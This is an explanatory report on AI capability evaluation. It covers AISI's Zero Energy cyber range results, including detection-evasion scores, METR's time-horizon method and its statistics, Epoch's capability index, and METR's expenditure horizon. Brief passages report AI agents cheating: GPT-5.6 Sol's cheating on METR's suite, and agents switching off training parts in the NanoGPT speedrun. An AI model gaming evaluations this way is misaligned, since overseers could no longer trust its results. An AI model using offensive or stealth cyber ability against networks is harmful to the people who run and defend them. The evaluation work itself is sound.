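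Irregular's tests give some reason to think the models are worse at hiding than at attacking. On separate tasks in evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. On finding and exploiting flaws, they scored 100% and 85%. If those tasks are a fair sample, the ability that got GPT-6 Astra through Zero Energy came with almost no improvement in stealth. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders.

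A mistake in the router's settings also made the range easier by letting the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first. The models still had no login details, but they were in the position of an attacker who is already inside the network. The result is therefore evidence about what they can do once inside, but not that they could have broken in from outside. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran on the same network, it would have had the same advantage, so the error doesn't explain the difference between the models.

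AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that protects stored login details, because they did not work well on simulated machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A network with both of these usual defences might have stopped some of the runs, but AISI did not test this.

OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were also off, so the success rates don't show what a member of the public could do with the released models.

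The size and design of the network could bias the result in either direction. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations rely on cloud services for logins and security. An agent that succeeds on Zero Energy might struggle with a larger network or with cloud defences. But real networks have careless users and old, forgotten systems, which give an attacker more opportunities.

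AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or help from a human expert could all improve performance, and AISI thinks the new behaviour it saw suggests abilities beyond those it measured. These are good reasons to think the models could solve harder ranges of the same kind, or solve this one faster. They don't show that the models would succeed against active defenders, which this range lacked, because a larger budget doesn't help an agent that a security team has already shut out.

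Irregular was more cautious. It concluded that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened" ones. This need not contradict AISI's result, because the two organisations used different targets, and a router error and missing Windows protections left Zero Energy less hardened than its designers had intended.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's reading

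Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also said the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

Even so, Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He bases this partly on the test and partly on the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds, and he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. According to Diario TI, he expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to fix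 flaws in exposed systems within hours.

Haigh also expects open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027, because AISI's measurements put them four to six months behind the leading models. This forecast is less certain, because AISI had cautioned earlier in the year that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps, such as those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

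### A test solved on first use

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it, and AISI now warns that new ranges could be out of date before they are finished. This may already have happened with Zero Energy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so a model that could solve the range may have been available before AISI ran its first test.

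The success rate on Zero Energy rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later. GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on this task, but the success rate can't distinguish it from GPT-6.2 Astra or measure any further improvement. Time and cost still can, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was about 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra's and cost about 60% less.

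Building ranges automatically would save time. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that assembles networks from publicly known flaws and checks that an attack can succeed from start to finish. The system produced 1,148 ranges based on 287 attack chains. But each range has a single planned route through known flaws, so they resemble The Last Ones more than Zero Energy. They test whether an agent can follow a long chain, but not whether it can find a way through a network whose designers tried to block every route.

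AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test models from other companies. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* also describes a new version with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Separate starts would show where an agent has trouble. If it reached the goal in 9 of 10 runs from inside but only 2 of 10 from outside, the main obstacle would be getting in. With only the outside start, evaluators would see a 20% success rate and could not tell whether the agent was poor at getting in or at working inside the network. The agents in *RangeFactory* had the opposite difficulty, often gaining a foothold and then failing to extend it.

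## Measuring ability by the length of task a system can complete

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which measures the length of a task by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The time horizon stays useful for longer than a success rate on a single test such as Zero Energy, because it puts tasks of very different difficulty on one scale.

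A horizon, given in minutes or hours, measures how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Repeating a task doesn't make it longer. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

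### From human times to a horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

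The agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. The suite that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. They fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

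Next, METR fits a curve to each model's results. The curve gives the probability *p* that the model completes a task that takes people a time *t*:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the difference is zero and *p* is 50%. METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, which changes the value of the slope but not the curve. Fitting the curve means finding the *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

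The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. It is the task length t at which b(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, because a success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts from its data and refits the curve to each sample.

### An example, and why failure is not a constant risk

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first published time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 as 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between 80% and 50%, so the slope is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

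A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings above the horizon. The formula gives a success rate of 1 / (1 + exp(0.41 × 1.73)), or about 33%. For a one-hour task, it gives a little over 70%. The 50% horizon is therefore a poor guide to what the model can do dependably, and the model can sometimes complete tasks much longer than the horizon.

The chain model from the section on planning leads to a different curve. If an agent has the same risk of a fatal error for every minute a task takes a human, its success rate has a half-life. It succeeds on half of the tasks of length *h*, a quarter of those twice as long and an eighth of those three times as long, so its success rate on tasks of length *t* is p = 2^(−t/h). The 80% horizon would then be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon. On a 16-hour task, the half-life model predicts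 10% success, compared with 33% for the fitted curve.

A mixture of tasks probably explains much of the difference. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A constant risk of failure would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. When some tasks of every length suit a model and others don't, its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, because it fails some short tasks and completes some long ones.

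Errors in the human completion times also flatten the curve of success against task length, because some tasks that look short are really long. In a March 2026 analysis, METR fitted a survival curve to the results of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February. The fit, which allowed the risk of failure to vary over the course of a task, put the 80% horizon at about 10% of the 50% horizon. A rough correction for errors in the human times raised this to 18%. A constant risk would give 32%, so these errors explain only part of the gap.

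### Three versions in a year

The 2025 paper found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and predicted that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. A working month of 167 hours is about 6.5 doublings above 110 minutes, which would take just under four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two years at four months.

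METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the originals were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and the table shows some of the results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
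|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The trend became steeper because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, even though no model had improved in the meantime. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in their distribution of difficulty, which changes what the suite measures. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests, but this had little effect on results from the new suite.

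In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Its software had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than those horizons, so METR has to extend the curve beyond most of its data, and a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The January figures in the table and the 289 and 27 minutes in the worked example predate the correction.

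METR's *February 2026 progress report* already called the suite nearly saturated, with few hard tasks left. The 16-hour warning mentioned in the first section came in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In June, METR could not get a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating.

### Why the intervals are so wide

METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement extremely noisy.

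This is because the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 also has a slope of about 0.41, so near the 50% point its success rate falls only about 10 percentage points each time task length doubles. An error of 10 points in the success rate on long tasks therefore changes the horizon by a factor of two. If the estimate rested on 31 long tasks, and the model always completed about half of them and never completed the others, the standard error of its success rate would be 9 points. The 95% interval for the horizon would then extend by about a factor of 3.3 in each direction, from roughly 3.6 to 40 hours.

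METR's real interval differs because the fit also uses the shorter tasks and has to estimate the slope. It extends further upwards because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. If a model solves most of the hardest tasks, its results would look much the same whether its horizon was 20 hours or 60.

More attempts per task would hardly reduce the uncertainty, since it comes from the small number of tasks. Halving the standard error in the example would require about 124 long tasks, and timing three people on each would take at least 3,000 hours of skilled work.

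Comparisons between models are more reliable than the intervals suggest. The intervals show how much a horizon might change with a new set of tasks, but METR tests all the models on the same set. If a suite contains unusually easy long tasks, every model benefits. There is good evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 is better than Claude Opus 4.5, although METR can't say precisely by how much.

### How much depends on the analysis

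In its March analysis, METR also tested how much other reasonable choices would have changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. Some figures in the table are calculated from percentage changes that METR reports.

| Analysis | 50% horizon (hours) | 80% horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, after the correction | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 | over 2 |
| Use one slope for all models | 8.4 | 1.6 |
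| Leave out tasks that are public | 7.2 | 0.9 |
| Correct for errors in human times | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for errors | 5.3 | 1.0 |

In the second row, counting the model's failures on short tasks as successes lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter, even though its record has improved. The logistic curve gives very easy tasks a success rate close to 100%, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted slope much shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Part of the reported 12 hours therefore came from failures on tasks that people finish in minutes.

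Using one slope for all models predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the standard method did, so 8.4 hours is probably the better estimate. The drop without public tasks is harder to interpret. It comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five research tasks that involve optimizing a program or model. Claude Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. So a real gain in one kind of work can add several hours to the horizon if that kind of work is common among the long tasks.

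All these results lie in the lower part of the published interval of 5 to 66 hours. The standard method probably overestimated the 50% horizon of the strongest model of early 2026 and may well have underestimated its 80% horizon. The choice of curve had less effect on the estimates for older models because the suite had enough tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

### The update of November 2026

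*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next version, TH2, on 20 November. TH2 is meant to provide evidence about how far public models could speed up AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, says the update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. It also has more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement, on which models did much worse. METR published a combined index, MCI, alongside the horizons.

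According to Newsroom America, METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, with a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months). This falls between the two doubling times METR measured with the previous suite, which were 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. Switching from the first suite to the second had by itself changed the doubling time by about 20%, so a difference of this size between TH2 and the older results is not evidence that progress has slowed or accelerated.

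Longer tasks supply the missing upper end, but human times for them are harder to obtain. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. When it compared earlier estimates with measured times, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

Errors of this kind affect the trend only if they are proportionally larger or smaller for long tasks than for short ones. If estimators overstated every length by 50%, all the horizons would be too long by the same proportion and the doubling time would stay the same. But if they were right about 10-hour tasks and thought that 50-hour tasks took 100 hours, a reported rise from 10 to 100 hours would really be a rise from 10 to 50. That is 2.3 doublings instead of the 3.3 METR had counted, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 5.1 months.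 METR has reason to expect an error in this direction, because when estimates are noisy, the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately those that were overestimated.

### Cyber horizons

AISI has applied the same idea to cybersecurity tasks. It first estimated that the length of task the best models could complete doubled every eight months, and later revised this to every 4.7 months. Over a year, that length would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Newer models have since scored above both trend lines. These results are consistent with METR's finding of faster growth since 2024, and they also show that a few new models can quickly overturn a trend fitted to a small number of earlier ones.

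AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. A common limit makes models of different ages comparable, but it holds back the strongest models most, because long tasks need the most tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy used about 29 times the limit. These horizons therefore estimate what a model can do with a small token budget, and the limit could make their growth appear to level off even if models keep improving.

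### The people behind the times

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR based its results on an exceedingly small and biased sample of its staff's peers. METR describes the people it pays as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That description removes any doubt about their competence but confirms that they are not typical programmers.

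A biased sample mainly affects the level of the horizon. If METR's testers work twice as fast as ordinary professionals, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to 24 hours of ordinary work, but the doubling time doesn't change. The small number of testers is the more serious weakness. METR estimates that 80% of individual times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. With four people per task, this factor falls to about 1.6 under the same noise model, but most of the longest tasks have no measured times.

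The method also uses only the times of people who succeeded. Suppose two people finish a task in four hours and three others give up after ten. METR records four hours, although the task would take most people much longer. This would understate the models' time horizon. METR acknowledges that its curve doesn't yet account for failed human attempts.

The testers also begin without knowing the project, as the agents do, so METR says that its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as what a new employee or freelance contractor could do in two hours. If the project's own programmers would need half an hour for the same task, then at that ratio a 12-hour horizon amounts to only three hours of their work. METR concludes that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could do a day of an experienced employee's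 work.

### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic grading. As Witkin notes, Kwa and colleagues listed ways in which the tasks differ from real work. Agents don't have to cooperate or compete with others, they rarely have to save a scarce resource, and few of the tasks punish a single mistake. Lee adds that in most workplaces, goals change during a project and people may disagree about whether the result is good. METR replies that it has measured part of the effect of these differences. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original suite, and METR also cites its holistic scoring of patches, described in the section on software engineering.

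OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we assume that every task in a group takes the geometric mean of the range's endpoints, METR's formula gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October.

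That is far below the 12 hours METR had estimated for a model released in February, though the two figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's staff know their own projects, and if the length estimates assume that knowledge, each task counts as fewer hours than it would for METR's testers. The growth rate is closer to METR's, with a doubling time of about five months.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam says that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly inside OpenAI between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The rough calculation supports him, putting the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. These figures could easily be wrong, because they lie far below the shortest tasks in the calculation. But they raise a doubt about METR's expectation that horizons at higher success rates will follow a similar trend,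 since they suggest that the 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon barely changes.

The objection is therefore strong against treating a horizon as the hours of real work a company could hand over to a system, but weaker against the claim that horizons are growing rapidly. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ widely between fields, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

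### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A horizon is informative only if tasks that take people longer are generally harder for models. METR calls human time a very imperfect proxy for difficulty, and GPT-5's divided results on tasks of similar length show that it misses much of what makes a task hard. Two of the public tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 also show this. Success at finding the formula behind a set of numbers rose from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83% for Claude Opus 4.6, but neither model ever succeeded at a small research exercise. OSWorld 2.0 also includes tasks that are short but hard.

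Human completion time is a better proxy for difficulty when averaged over many tasks than for any single task. A model with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take people two hours, but it may well always succeed or always fail at a particular one, depending on the kind of task. METR has considered allowing for this by fitting a separate difficulty for each task. This might predict individual results better, but the horizon would no longer depend on human time alone and so would be harder to understand.

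### Exponential growth or a curve that levels off

Ge and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons instead of an exponential and argued that growth had already passed its fastest point. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at a ceiling. In its 2025 paper, METR had found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight-line or hyperbolic trend. METR rejects a sigmoid because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. The early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the fitted ceiling.

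A standard sigmoid grows fastest at half its ceiling. If the growth rate had already peaked when Claude Opus 4.5 led with a horizon of 320 minutes, no later model could exceed about 10.7 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but its interval starts at 5 hours, so this result alone can't rule out an early peak. The continued exponential growth that METR reported in November, on a suite with much longer tasks, is stronger evidence against one.

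If, as METR argues, the early part of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, then METR's own good exponential fit can't rule out a slowdown that has not yet begun. The data support the claim that horizons on well-defined technical tasks have grown exponentially so far. Forecasting when they will reach a month or a year requires separate reasons to think that whatever drives the growth, such as more computing power and better training methods, will continue at the same pace.

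## Combined capability indices and cost comparisons with humans

Most tests of AI systems saturate within a few years, and some within months, so no single test can follow several generations of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of tests that are too hard or too easy to separate two models. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. The later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reading. Ho and colleagues link many such tests into one scale. Their method uses existing scores, so unlike METR's time horizon, it doesn't require timing people on the tasks.

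### Linking tests through shared models

Examination boards have a similar problem when different pupils sit different papers. If some pupils sit both papers, their marks show which paper is harder, and the board can then compare pupils who sat only one. The statistical method for doing this is called item response theory. It gives each pupil an ability and each question a difficulty, and predicts the chance of a correct answer from the difference between the two. Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to AI models and whole tests:

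score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is the test's slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when the tasks in a test are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability then takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them. METR's curve has the same shape but uses the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty.

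Suppose models A and B take Test 1, and models B and C take Test 2. For simplicity, let both slopes equal 1 and set the difficulty of Test 1 to 0.

| Model | Score on Test 1 | Score on Test 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | not taken | −0.4 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 1.4 |
| C | not taken | 60% | 3.2 |

The scores on Test 1 give the abilities of A and B directly. B scored 20% on Test 2, so that test's difficulty is 2.8, which is 1.4 above B's ability. C scored 60% on Test 2, so C's ability is 3.2, which is 0.4 above the test's difficulty. A and C have no test in common, but the formula predicts that C would score 96% on Test 1 and that A would score 4% on Test 2.

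The estimate of C's ability depends on B's results. If B had scored 30% on Test 2, perhaps because the evaluator used a better scaffold, the test's estimated difficulty would drop to 2.2 and C's estimated ability to 2.6, even though C's score had not changed. The estimate also depends on the test's slope. If Test 2 had a slope of 2, the gap between B and C would be 0.9 instead of 1.8, and two scores are too few to determine the slope. A usable index therefore needs many models scored on many of the same tests.

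### How Epoch AI sets the scale

Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results appear. For the original paper, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They left out models with results on three tests or fewer. Some scores came from Epoch AI's own runs under consistent conditions. Others came from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models, which can distort the links in the same way as B's changed score.

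The fitting software starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones, with a small penalty for extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between ability and difficulty. Halving all the abilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index stretches and shifts this scale, putting GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, so one original unit equals about 23 index points.

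A gain of ten points is then about 0.43 of an original unit, and its effect depends on the test. On a test with a slope of 1, it would raise a score from 50% to 61%. On a test with a slope of 5, it would raise the same score to 90%, but a model that already scored 99% would gain less than one percentage point. The index therefore does not directly measure how many more tasks a model can do.

Ho and colleagues suggest comparing a gain with a familiar one. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 24 points, so ten points is roughly 40% of that step. They also found that their ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, which would make ten points a fourfold increase. But he also calculates that horizons inferred from the index are 33 times as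 long as those OpenAI's agents achieve on OpenAI's own research tasks, so the rule can't convert points into hours of real work.

### The index since 2023

The best model on Epoch AI's index scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1) and 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5 after 13 months. That is about 16 points a year, so the pace has changed little since 2024. The leaders have since changed, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) places the two models in its title at the top of the index.

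Each new score can shift every value, because Epoch AI estimates all model abilities and benchmark difficulties together. For example, o1's value is 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Changes this small hardly affect a trend over several years, but they matter when two companies' models are less than a point apart.

Estimates of the growth rate vary more, because they depend on the period and on which models and tests the index includes. Epoch AI later estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. The two rates cover different periods and may draw on different tests, so they don't show that OpenAI is moving faster than the rest of the industry.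 With Anthropic's version, the estimated speed-up since October 2025 rose from 1.7 to 1.9 times when METR included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Human time and difficulty for models

Item response theory can also test the assumption behind time horizons, that a task's difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks and estimated this relationship from the data. Difficulty rose almost steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the growth from GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes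 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 was between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian's method also predicted results left out of the fit better than the standard method did.

MCI, the combined index in METR's November 2026 update, covers abilities relevant to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that these abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A combined index has an advantage in measuring them because it can, in principle, include results on tasks without a reliable estimate of how long humans take.

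Some of the new tasks in the update show where measurement becomes difficult. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A task that every model fails adds little to a combined index, because the results don't show how far it is beyond the best model's ability. Similarly, Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most models still score near zero on them.

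### What a single number leaves out

A single number can describe a model well only if models that are better at one thing tend to be better at everything. This is largely true of the tests in the index. On tests with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' predictions accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models.

The exceptions vary by developer and type of task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on programming and Google on work with images. A customer choosing a model for either kind of work would learn more from the separate benchmark scores than from the combined index.

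Success rates can differ widely between tasks even within one field. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded on 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so these rates also depend on how hard the chosen tasks were. Even so, the gap is wide enough that an average success rate would be a poor guide to either kind of task.

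The choice of tests also affects the index. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in programming and 1 in image tasks. An index with eight programming tests and two image tests would put it at about 2.6, while an index with five of each would put it at about 2. Neither index is wrong, but they could rank the model differently against a competitor whose abilities are more even. Epoch AI can include only tests that someone has built and run on enough models, and automatically graded tests are the cheapest to build and run.

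Developers also train their models for the kinds of tasks in these tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields, where training is easier because software can check the answers. Progress had not accelerated in the same way on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools. That comparison is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

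The acceleration in 2024 is therefore well supported for technical work with checkable answers, but much less so for other work. METR's horizons also show faster growth since 2024, but they cover similar work, so they add little evidence that the acceleration was general. Hong's result is another reason not to read the index broadly. She tested six models on real work at Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

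A more basic objection is that the scores may only rank models, because the size of the gaps between them depends on the curve used in the formula. Under the formula's curve, going from 98% to 99% on a test counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. Under another common S-shaped curve, based on the normal distribution, it counts only as much as going from 50% to 61%. Both curves put the models in the same order on any one test, but the gaps differ in size, especially for scores near 0% or 100%.

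The same progress can also look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 of their units a year, which is a linear trend. Their formula for converting ability, C, into a time horizon in minutes is exp(3.69C − 4.58), so the same yearly gain multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. We therefore can't tell from either shape whether AI is improving at a constant or an increasing rate. The index is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5 on tests of this kind, and that the gap is large compared with the one between neighbouring releases. It can't show that one model is twice as capable as another, because its zero is arbitrary.

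### The budget at which people become cheaper

METR's expenditure horizon compares agents with people in terms of money, which has a fixed unit and a true zero. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which a person and an agent produce the same improvement. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. The budget covers human labour, the cost of running the agent, and the computing power for experiments. METR got the idea from its earlier tests, in which agents often did cheap, simple tasks faster than people but fell behind as tasks became harder and budgets grew.

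METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. The interviews and the model's estimates both gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. Most of that time was spent on ideas that failed.

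If an agent gains 1% for its first $1,000 and then makes no more progress, its expenditure horizon is $2,500, because a person would have to spend that much to gain the same 1%. An agent that makes no real progress has a horizon of zero.

Six models worked alone on the record-holding program from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation. GPT-5.5 improved the program's speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At METR's estimated rate, a person with $10,000 would have improved it by about 4%.

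The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could go into the project, but described most of them as adjustments to settings. He praised one low-level optimisation by GPT-5.5. Agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

METR calls its estimate of what a 1% gain costs people very uncertain, and the horizons depend directly on it. If the cost were $5,000, the agent in the example would have a horizon of $5,000 instead of $2,500. METR's figure for the total human effort in the contest, about $250,000, gives some reason to doubt the estimate. A 33-fold improvement is equivalent to about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at $2,500 each. The two figures could both be right if the early gains were much cheaper. In that case, gains from the highly optimised program that the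 agents started with might cost people more than $2,500, and the agents' horizons would be too low.

The $2,500 human cost may also reflect some help from AI. In April 2026, METR published a note that classified human and agent contributions to the speedrun. If the human contributors used agents, the $2,500 is the cost of a person with AI assistance, and the agents would look better compared with people working without AI.

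The trial did not include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance, which could raise its horizon. The published range comes from testing earlier models on one optimisation problem, so it provides little evidence about newer models or other research.

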